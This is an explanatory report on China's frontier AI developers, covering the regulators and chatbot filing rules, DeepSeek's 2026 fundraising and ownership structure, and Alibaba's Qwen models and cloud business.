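# Chinese frontier AI developers and their institutional environment

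## The companies, the regulators and the basic terms

China's frontier AI developers are the companies that train the country's most capable general-purpose AI models, including those behind chatbots such as DeepSeek and Doubao. Some are start-ups a few years old, while others are large companies that already ran search engines, online shops or messaging apps. They compete with US developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train their models under US export controls on advanced chips, and answer at home to the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs. The field is crowded and its leaders change. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three US frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025, when its sudden success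 wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US technology shares.

### Technical terms

A model of this kind consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Using all of them for every word takes a lot of computation. Most large Chinese models therefore use a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the model into many sub-networks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each piece of text.

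An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run. The licence may carry conditions, and the training data usually stay private. After publication, the developer has little control over the weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use them for anything, including cyberattacks. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's app or its API (application programming interface), a connection that lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its answers, usually for a fee. Many developers both publish a model's weights and sell API access to it. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, which is much cheaper than reaching the same ability from scratch.

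### The main developers

New versions appear every few months. In August 2026 Webster counted DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the recent open releases. By November Zhipu had released GLM 5.3, another open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, used it in a hacking test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

| Developer | Founded | City | Type of owner | Flagship family (latest version reported in 2026) | Open weights? |
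|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Hangzhou | Hedge-fund spin-off | DeepSeek V4 (August) | Yes |
| Alibaba (Qwen team) | 1999 | Hangzhou | Listed platform | Qwen | Some versions |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | Beijing | University spin-off, now listed | GLM 5.3 (November) | Yes |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Beijing | Venture-backed start-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Yes for Kimi K3 |
| ByteDance | 2012 | Beijing | Privately held platform | Doubao | Mostly closed |
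| Baidu | 2000 | Beijing | Listed platform | Ernie | Some versions |
| Tencent | 1998 | Shenzhen | Listed platform | Hunyuan | Some versions |
| Huawei | 1987 | Shenzhen | Employee-owned equipment maker | Pangu | Some versions |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Shanghai | Start-up, now listed | MiniMax | Some versions |
| StepFun | 2023 | Shanghai | Venture-backed start-up | Step | Some versions |

For the older companies the founding year is that of the parent, which in every case is far older than its language models.

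### How far behind the United States

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. On 26 October, a South Korean technology newspaper reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the overall index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, three points behind the top US model (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). That probably understates the current gap, because two weeks later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on a separate measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

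Points on an index are hard to picture, and time is easier. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed US ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The lag also varies with the skill under test. On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model of October 2026 level with the top closed models of six to seven months before. (Open-weight and Chinese are different categories, though they overlap heavily at the top.)

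All of this covers only models that outsiders can test. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to a select group of American organisations (Shen, 2026, *South China Morning Post*). A ranking of public models would have left it out, as it would any model that a Chinese company keeps to itself.

### Who decides what

No single Chinese regulator is in charge of AI. The main authority for public chatbots is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has one name as a government agency and another as the office of a party commission on cybersecurity. The CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), a draft revision of the country's general internet rules, sets out how regulators divide the work. The CAC enforces the rules on online content across the country. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the telecommunications authority, controls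 market entry and network resources. The police handle network security and online crime. The draft also requires everyone who runs or supervises an internet service to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party.

Other bodies come in when a developer wants money or wants to take something abroad:

- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, writes the national economic plans and steers large investments. According to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, the commission said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on a national AI law.
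- The Ministry of Commerce decides which technologies need a licence to leave China. These are Chinese export controls, separate from the US controls on chips, and they can reach AI models.
- The China Securities Regulatory Commission oversees share listings, and a mainland company needs to clear its paperwork with the commission before it lists in Hong Kong or overseas.
- The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection investigates corruption and breaches of party rules among party members. It has no role in approving products.

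The party-state also works from inside companies, through party committees and state shareholdings.

### From model to public chatbot

The CAC and six other bodies issued the central rules, a set of interim measures on generative AI, on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. An English text, AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), shows that the duties attach to the service rather than the model. The measures cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, by app or API. They exempt companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, so a developer can train a model and use it in-house without filing under them.

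Article 17 adds a heavier duty for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The quoted phrase is vague and easily covers a general chatbot.

Compliance starts with the training data. The 2023 measures require lawful sources, respect for intellectual property, and consent for personal information. A national standard in force since 1 November 2025, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), sets numerical tests for such requirements. A developer must sample each data source before collecting from it and again afterwards, and can't use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". CSET is a think tank at Georgetown University. Its translator notes that Chinese has one word for both "safety" and "security",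 which is why English versions of these rules switch between the two.

Next the company tests the model against the 31 risks listed in the standard. Eight are violations of socialist core values, including incitement to subvert state power, pornography and false information, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. There is no separate entry for help with biological weapons or for an AI system that escapes human control. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks, updates it at least monthly, and must show that at least 90 percent of the sampled answers contain none of the risks. The standard defines those answers as the model's direct output, before any other processing. Adding a filter afterwards should therefore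 not enable a failing model to pass, so the company has to train much of the political caution into the model's weights.

For a separate test of refusals, the company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so on paper a chatbot cannot pass by refusing every political question.

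After completing the tests, the company files with the regulators. The standard's 2024 predecessor, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, required providers to carry out the assessment and submit the report with their filing. Article 17 mentions only the filing of algorithms, but the CAC runs a further filing for generative services under the same measures. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, calls this a "dual filing". The algorithm is filed with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the provincial office. In Beijing, where officials now guide applicants individually, filing takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

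A company that only builds an app on someone else's filed model faces a lighter requirement, which is to register with the local CAC office. Either way, the live product must show the model's name and the filing or registration number prominently or on its product page.

Labelling is the newest routine requirement. Since 1 September 2025, the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025) have required providers to attach a label that users can see or hear and to write a hidden one into the file's metadata. App stores must check a generative AI app's labelling materials before listing it, and the company must submit the same kind of materials when it files. In a typical response, Zhipu's Qingyan chatbot began to display an "AI-generated" notice and add a disclaimer to text that users copy out (Caixin Global, 2025). A provider may leave off the visible label at a user's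 request if the user agreement spells out who is then responsible and the provider keeps the logs for six months.

After launch, the provider must stop any illegal output it finds, retrain the model to correct the fault and report the matter. Inspectors may ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. If a company refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

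It is harder to judge how strictly officials apply all this. The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025 marks the standard as recommended, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it. CSET doubts that the more demanding parts are enforceable when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax themselves helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Officials do enforce rules against the wider market. Merits & Tree report that the first stage of a CAC campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules.

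The number of filed generative AI services has grown quickly, from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025) and 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The latest count, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, plus 955 registered apps and functions that run on filed models.

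The figure of 1,245 overstates the number of independently developed Chinese models, and frontier developers account for a small part of it. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* breaks down 201 filings in the capital into 92 models that companies developed independently and 109 that they fine-tuned (trained further for a particular use) from models already on the register. Eighty of the 201 are industry-specific.

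The procedure is still changing. In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued separate measures for AI services that imitate human companions, which, among other things, bar providers from passing users' conversations to third parties, as GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reported. Those measures took effect in July. The July draft of the internet rules contains a new section on AI-based services. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the rules would bar companies from forcing people to use AI features or using algorithms to evade supervision, and would strengthen the response to larger AI safety risks. The CAC took public comments on the draft until 2 August 2026.

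## DeepSeek: from a hedge fund's research arm to state and corporate investors

The filing rules apply equally to every public chatbot, regardless of who owns the developer. Ownership affects other decisions, such as whether to give a model away, how long to wait for revenue and who pays for the chips. DeepSeek's ownership changed faster than that of any other large Chinese developer. Until the spring of 2026 the company had never taken outside money. By November, outside investors, including Tencent, China Mobile and a national AI fund, had put in about 136 billion yuan ($20 billion).

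### The hedge fund and its computing clusters

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, also founded. High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, which means it uses computer models to decide what to buy and sell. It built its own clusters, large sets of linked chips that work on a single job. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a technical paper, describes a cluster called Fire-Flyer 2 with 10,000 A100 chips from the US company Nvidia.

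The engineers saved money by buying the version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot instead of Nvidia's ready-made DGX servers. This version has slower links between chips, so they wrote software to compensate. One program combines the results that the chips compute separately, another manages storage so that reading data doesn't clog the network, and a third handles hardware failures. The cluster reached 80 percent of the Nvidia system's performance on less than 60 percent of the power and for about half the construction cost, which works out to roughly 1.6 times as much computing per yuan. High-Flyer therefore had chips, and people who knew how to run thousands of them together, before it developed a chatbot.

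In 2023 the fund's AI unit became a separate company, DeepSeek. Liang has since described its purpose as largely non-commercial. 虎嗅's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) quotes him as saying that the first few dozen employees never thought about getting rich or going public, and that anyone who had would not have joined. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who said that in May 2026 he told prospective investors DeepSeek wanted to do whatever made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. His long-term goal is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human abilities in all areas. These statements date from 2026, and he made some of them while raising money, so they are weaker evidence of what he wanted in 2023. But they fit the company's behaviour in the years between fairly well.

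### Three years without investors

*DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that High-Flyer paid for everything from its balance sheet. The US technology news site The Information says instead that the money came from Liang's personal wealth. Since the fund is his, nobody outside could demand a product or a return in either case.

DeepSeek used that freedom to publish its models' weights and much of its engineering, and it made almost no effort to earn money. Its revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan, which The Information put at roughly ten times its 2025 total. That implies sales of under 50 million yuan ($7 million) in 2025, the year it became the world's best-known Chinese AI company.

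*DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) reports that many people in the Chinese industry credit DeepSeek's technical success to this arrangement. The arrangement surely helped, but it can't have been necessary, because Moonshot has depended on venture capital and its best model ranked close behind the leading US ones in October.

Trading profits were limited, while computing and staff costs were growing. DeepSeek gave its staff options, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. But without an outside investor to put a price on the company, nobody could tell what the options were worth, and some employees came to regard theirs as waste paper, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). Meanwhile, Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share, and the price later reached HK$2,980.

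Rivals hired away several DeepSeek researchers. Luo Fuli, a core contributor to the V3 model, went to the phone maker Xiaomi for a reported 10 million yuan a year. Guo Daya, a central researcher on the R1 reasoning model, moved to ByteDance for a package of nearly 100 million yuan, and Wang Bingxuan, who helped develop DeepSeek's first language model, joined Tencent.

DeepSeek sought outside capital in April 2026. The Information reported that alarm over Anthropic's restricted Mythos model prompted the move. Costs and staff departures had been mounting for longer, so Mythos probably explains the timing of the fundraising better than DeepSeek's need for the money.

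### The June round

DeepSeek raised a little over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first round, which closed in June. Liang was the largest contributor, with about 20 billion yuan, although some observers had expected a large state semiconductor fund to lead the round. Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL and an affiliated investment firm 5 billion. JD.com, NetEase and the venture firms IDG Capital and Monolith contributed about 3 billion each. As The Information noted in May, CATL had a commercial interest in the sector because it was trying to sell more power equipment to AI data centres.

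These investors put their money into a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, which holds shares in DeepSeek. Limited partners supply capital and share in any gains, while a managing partner makes the decisions. Liang owns 99 percent of Chengli's managing partner, a small company called Hangzhou Chengce, so he decides how the partnership votes.

The outside investors get privileged financial information and a first claim on shares in later rounds, both common in venture deals. They also accepted a five-year ban on selling, which is less common. According to 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地*, people close to Liang told The Information that the ban was a way to screen out investors who wanted a quick exit. Liang's team also insisted on checking the identity of every limited partner behind the participating funds, so that shares could not end up with unknown owners.

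The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, got different terms from the other investors. It invested about 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, received voting rights, and is not bound by the five-year ban. Accounts differ on whether the ban covers the fund, apparently because of careless wording. 陈 first writes that all investors face the ban, then names the state fund as the single exception. 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026) likewise applies the ban to investors who hold their shares indirectly, and the state fund holds its shares directly.

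东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that, according to company registry records from July, the state fund holds 0.28 percent of DeepSeek and Chengli holds 8.52 percent. Tencent holds about a third of Chengli, and CATL and its affiliate together hold about a sixth, which matches the press figures of 10 billion and 5 billion yuan out of 30 billion. If the state fund paid 0.98 billion yuan for its 0.28 percent, DeepSeek was worth about 350 billion yuan ($52 billion). That is lower than in some reports, such as Jiang's, which gives 400 billion. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) estimates the valuation at 320 to 350 billion yuan, based on filings by listed companies with small indirect stakes.

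Liang's 20 billion yuan is harder to trace. DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum used to calculate each owner's share of a Chinese company, rose from 15 million yuan to 16.45 million in July. The two new shareholders account for the whole increase, so Liang's money must have entered by another route or at another time. Because the headline figure of 50 billion yuan includes his contribution, new outside capital in the June round was closer to 31 billion.

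### The autumn round

DeepSeek went back to investors in mid-July, a month after closing the first round. It sought 50 billion yuan and raised about 105.5 billion ($15.8 billion), at a reported valuation of 615.5 billion. The company has not confirmed these sums, but registry changes that came to light on 19 November confirm the deal and its participants. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, puts the stake of the new investment vehicle, Hangzhou Chengyan, at 17.265 percent. If the round raised 105.5 billion yuan, the registry figures imply a valuation of about 605 billion, close to the reported figure.

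Thirty-one new partners joined Chengyan. Tencent and CATL came back with about 10 billion yuan each. The state telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom are on the list, and so are an investment arm of Citic Securities, a state-backed broker, and a fund linked to the insurer China Life. Others make things that a model developer needs or could run on, including the memory-chip designer GigaDevice and the phone maker Vivo. State investors supplied about 27 percent of the money, against 2 percent in June, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*. (The June figure covers only the national AI fund. Several state banks also had tiny indirect stakes by then, through a state environmental fund.)

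The table combines both rounds. The autumn amounts are based on each investor's registered share of Chengyan, with Tencent's 9.57 percent counted as 10 billion yuan. The last column is an estimate from the same records. Liang's figure starts from the 84.29 percent that 虎嗅 reported in July and assumes he has neither bought nor sold shares since.

| Investor | June round (billion yuan) | Autumn round (billion yuan) | Approximate share of DeepSeek in November 2026 |
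|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | none reported | 70% |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 | 4.0% |
| CATL and affiliates | 5 | 10 | 2.8% |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 | 1.9% |
| China Mobile | none | 8 | 1.3% |
| Citic Securities | none | 8 | 1.3% |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 | 1.1% |
| China Life-linked fund | none | 5 | 0.8% |
| JD.com | 3 | none | 0.7% |
| China Telecom | none | 3 | 0.5% |
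| National AI fund | 1 | possibly 1 | 0.2–0.4% |

DeepSeek issued slightly more new shares in the autumn than Chengyan received. The remainder, about 0.16 percent of the company, went to one or more existing shareholders and was worth around 1 billion yuan at the round's price. The national AI fund is the most likely buyer, because 腾讯科技 reported in September that the fund planned to invest again.

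Control works as it did in June. Chengyan has the same managing partner as Chengli (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*), and the investors again have no votes. Hangzhou Chengce's share of Chengyan's capital fell from 83.33 percent to 0.0001 percent when outside investors came in, but it still runs the partnership.

The bargaining was just as one-sided. In *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, a report for the financial newspaper *STAR Market Daily*, 杨 (2026) writes that investors who asked for changes to the terms were told there was nothing to negotiate. They received little information about the company. DeepSeek vetted lists of proposed backers and rejected at least one that several funds had been courting. Some industrial companies could take part only by first joining a venture firm's fund, which put another layer between them and DeepSeek. One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules barred it from this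 kind of structure.

### What the money is for

The stated purposes of the fundraising are computing, model development, and keeping and hiring staff, according to a Reuters report summarised in 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026). The Information reported in October that DeepSeek had doubled its autumn fundraising target partway through because high-end Nvidia chips were getting more expensive and the company wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst.

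The two rounds, which total some 156 billion yuan, far exceed what DeepSeek needs to cover its current losses. It lost about 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, and at that pace the money would last more than a century. The accounting loss understates the cash spent on chips and buildings, because accountants spread those purchases over several years, but even so the company must be planning to spend on a much larger scale.

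DeepSeek's revenue is growing fast from a tiny base. In July The Information put its annualised revenue, usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, at $400 million or more. That implies at least $33 million a month, but revenue for the first seven months of the year totalled only about $71 million. Both figures can be right only if most of the $71 million came in the last two or three of those months.

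DeepSeek is also preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. In September, Citic Securities, whose investment arm later joined the autumn round, was examining the company's books, though the two had not yet signed the formal agreement that starts preparation for a listing. Later that month, Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture firm GL Ventures, became DeepSeek's first chief financial officer. In November, the company reportedly planned to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* had reported in July that the filing could come in early 2027, depending on when the accounts were ready.

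Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list. Competition for staff is at least part of why he changed his mind. He hopes the proceeds will pay for better incentives, a source told 金融界. A listing would also give employees' options a daily market price, as Zhipu's did, and would do so years before most of the June investors are allowed to sell.

### Who controls DeepSeek

Some people think Liang has taken money from many investors while keeping control of DeepSeek. Others think the company has joined a network of state and corporate owners and will come to act like a member of it. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) leans towards the second view, describing a former "geek team" that now has the backing of much of Chinese industry.

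The share terms clearly support the first. Liang owns about 70 percent of the company and, through Hangzhou Chengce, votes another 24 percent held by the two partnerships, which gives him roughly 94 percent of the votes. 虎嗅 credits him with all of them, but that overlooks the national AI fund. The fund has too few votes to decide anything, and the reported terms mention no veto or board seat that would give it more influence. State investors together supplied more than a quarter of the money raised in the autumn and got a claim on about 5 percent of the company. A shareholder who wanted DeepSeek to stop publishing its weights or to raise its prices would have to persuade Liang.

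Investors without votes can still influence DeepSeek. The company looked for backers it could do business with, and 杨 reports that some of the internet companies in the round will later work with it. Telecom operators sell cloud services to companies, and phone makers decide which assistant comes with a handset, so an investor of this kind could put pressure on DeepSeek through a contract. Tencent is the largest outside investor, but it also trains competing models and hired one of DeepSeek's early researchers.

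The founder's control protects DeepSeek from impatient investors much more than from the party-state, which has little need of shares to influence the company. The party-state approves chatbots and supervises stock market listings whether or not it owns part of the company, and officials who want something from DeepSeek have only the founder to convince.

These terms may change. 腾讯科技 reported in September that DeepSeek was considering shortening the autumn investors' ban on selling shares from five years to three, and adopting a more conventional shareholding structure, to meet the requirements for a STAR Market listing.

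## Alibaba's Qwen: a model developer inside a cloud company

Qwen is Alibaba's family of AI models. Alibaba Cloud introduced it in April 2023 under the Chinese name Tongyi Qianwen and began publishing weights that August. Qwen's researchers have never needed outside investors, because Alibaba's shopping sites earn enough to fund their work. But they work for a listed company that reports its results every quarter and reorganised its AI business several times in 2026.

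Like DeepSeek, Alibaba gives models away, but it also has computing to sell to the people who use them.

### How free models bring in paying customers

A company that downloads an open Qwen model still needs computers to run it. Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba published in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Even at one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2.4 terabytes, the combined memory of 30 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation required but not the memory, because the model may use any of its sub-networks for the next piece of text. Few companies own that much hardware, so most that want to run the model will rent computers from a cloud provider.

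Smaller versions make it easy for developers to start using Qwen. TechNode's *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported that Alibaba planned to release a Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters alongside the large one. A model that small fits on a single chip. A developer can test it for free, build a product around it, and pay for the bigger model once the product has users.

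Alibaba charges customers who use its models through Alibaba Cloud. Companies that run its open models in their own data centres mostly pay no fee, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). The same is presumably true of companies that run Qwen on a rival's cloud, so a competitor can earn the revenue from hosting a model that Alibaba paid to train.

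Alibaba told investors in a June 2026 filing that its cloud growth now came from models, AI computing and agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) instead of ordinary computing and storage. AI products made up 30 percent of the cloud business's sales to outside customers in the first quarter of 2026. It is hard to tell how many of those customers came because of Qwen. Alibaba Cloud already led the Chinese AI cloud market in 2025, with a 38.1 percent share according to the research firm Omdia. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) also lists AI laboratories among the customers behind the recent growth, and a laboratory that rents chips to train its own model does not need Qwen. Qwen's free weights probably help Alibaba sell computing, but it is unclear how much.

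### What Alibaba spends and earns

Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to the results quoted in 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Its spending for the six months to September was 118 billion yuan. Alibaba said it invested about 120 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure in the whole year to September 2025, so the pace has roughly doubled, though the newer figures cover the whole group and slightly overstate the increase. Alibaba also paid higher prices for chip components in 2026, so its computing capacity has probably grown less than its spending.

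The table below compares the two quarters. The June figures are Alibaba's own. The September figures come from 饶, except the shopping profit, which comes from 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). "Adjusted profit" excludes interest, tax, staff share awards and write-downs.

| Billion yuan | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, whole group | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| AI cloud revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
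| of which AI-related products | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| AI cloud adjusted profit | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| AI labs and apps revenue | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AI labs and apps adjusted loss | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| E-commerce adjusted profit | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Free cash flow, whole group | −44.7 | −34.5 |

E-commerce still earns more than four times as much as the cloud, but it is hardly growing. Advertising fees and commissions from merchants on Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's main Chinese shopping sites, fell 5 percent in the September quarter, but would have risen 1 percent without an accounting change.

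Cloud revenue grew 53 percent from a year earlier. Sales to outside customers rose 64 percent, so sales to Alibaba's own units, including Qwen, grew more slowly and don't explain the cloud's growth. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports that recurring outside revenue, which excludes computing equipment, grew 67 percent, so one-off hardware sales don't explain it either.

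Free cash flow, the money left from operations after investment, has been negative in both quarters. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive only after that, 饶 reports. The company can afford to wait, as it held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of June and raised another HK$80 billion from a share sale in August. At the average outflow of the two quarters, the June reserve alone would last three years, not counting any debts.

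Chips limit Alibaba's cloud growth more than money does. On 16 November the US government announced new export controls on chips, and three days later Wu told investors that Alibaba might cut its long-term targets for computing capacity. He also said the target for cloud revenue growth next year might fall to between 30 and 45 percent, as 凤凰网 reported. Wu kept the goal of more than $100 billion a year in cloud sales to outside customers by 2030. Growth of 30 percent a year would take the cloud's annualised revenue from about $36 billion now to $104 billion in four years. But the $36 billion includes sales within Alibaba, so growth at the bottom of the new range would probably miss the goal. Alibaba hopes that chips it designs itself will fill part of the gap, and it is already training the next Qwen on them, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*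 (2026).

### A year of reorganisation

Qwen began in Alibaba's cloud business, but the company now runs the two as separate units. In the June quarter it put its model laboratories, the consumer Qwen app and the QwenWork agent for office tasks into a new unit, AI Labs and Applications. Its accounts had previously listed all three under "all others", alongside businesses such as maps, films and video games. The cloud group merged with T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer, to form AI Cloud and Compute Services.

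This split makes it hard to judge whether Qwen pays for itself. If a company rents computers because of a free model, the cloud unit records the sale and the laboratories bear the cost of training. The 10.5 billion yuan loss in the September quarter also includes the Qwen app, whose costs rise with every question users ask. Alibaba attributed the increase from 3.4 billion yuan a year earlier to more investment in AI capabilities and the expense of running the app.

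In September The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* reported that Dayiheng Liu, a senior AI researcher at Alibaba, had become head of Qwen's language models. The report relies on two employees, who said the appointment made the team's leadership clearer after several reorganisations earlier in the year.

There is little evidence that these changes reflect a struggle between researchers who want freedom and managers who want products. Alibaba says it merged the units to connect model research with consumer apps and office software, and repeated reorganisations can have many causes. The new structure could still lead to such a conflict, because researchers now share a profit-and-loss account with apps that cost more to run as they gain users. A manager who has to reduce the loss can cut research projects as well as app budgets. The unit's loss shrank by 3.4 billion yuan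 between the June and September quarters, but the totals don't show where the savings came from.

### From open Qwen3.8 to closed Qwen4-Max

Alibaba published the weights of one flagship model in August 2026 and withheld those of the next in November. TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported that Alibaba had previewed the first of these, Qwen3.8, in July and promised to release the weights soon. Users could try the preview only through Alibaba's own services. The full version followed on 3 August, again through the API first, with the weights due a week later. Releasing the weights last made Alibaba the only provider of its newest model for a few weeks.

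When Qwen3.8-Max launched, Alibaba's Qwen ranked second only to Anthropic's Claude models on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, TechNode reported. Alibaba later opened the model's weights, as it confirmed to shareholders on 20 August.

Between the launch and the release of the weights, TechNode reported that Alibaba planned to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned with its next open-weight model. That would have brought in money from companies that run Qwen outside Alibaba's cloud. Negotiations were continuing, and Alibaba had not settled the percentage. The report is evidence of what Alibaba wanted in early August, but it doesn't establish what the final licence required. A revenue share would be hard to collect, because a developer can't see how much anyone uses a model that runs on someone else's computers. That may be why the plan covered only large users,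 which are easier to identify and sue.

Alibaba avoided the problem with Qwen4-Max by not releasing the model's weights. The model came out on 16 November after a limited preview that began on 11 November, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). (饶 dates the release to September, which may refer to an earlier announcement.) Customers use it through Alibaba's apps or the API, which costs $1.50 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $4.50 per million output tokens.

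Alibaba reversed its August decision when it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, but it had already withheld those of two earlier flagships, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max. Stan writes that Alibaba's earlier flagships were open, which is true of only some of them, including Qwen2-72B in 2024, Qwen3-235B-A22B in 2025 and Qwen3.8-Max.

The new model has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max, so its size can't be the reason for keeping it closed. The most likely reason is money. Alibaba had been looking for a way to charge for its open models since at least August, its AI unit was losing billions, and API customers pay for every token. Official pressure is another possibility, since Webster asked in August whether Beijing would crack down on open-weight models.

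Closing the weights is commercially risky because developers who want an open model can turn to another Chinese company, and Qwen4-Max isn't clearly better than its rivals. In Alibaba's own results, it scored 75.7 on the programming test DeepSWE, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On another programming test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5, far behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Alibaba can make a better case on cost, since the average task in its internal test of office work cost $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, compared with $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max.

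### What Qwen gains and loses inside Alibaba

Qwen's clearest advantage over an independent start-up is Alibaba's money. Alibaba's AI labs and apps lost about 24 billion yuan in six months, while DeepSeek lost 0.7 billion in seven. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Alibaba was also paying to promote and run a mass-market app. Still, DeepSeek's two funding rounds would cover losses on Alibaba's scale for only about three years, while Alibaba can offset its losses with profits from its shopping business.

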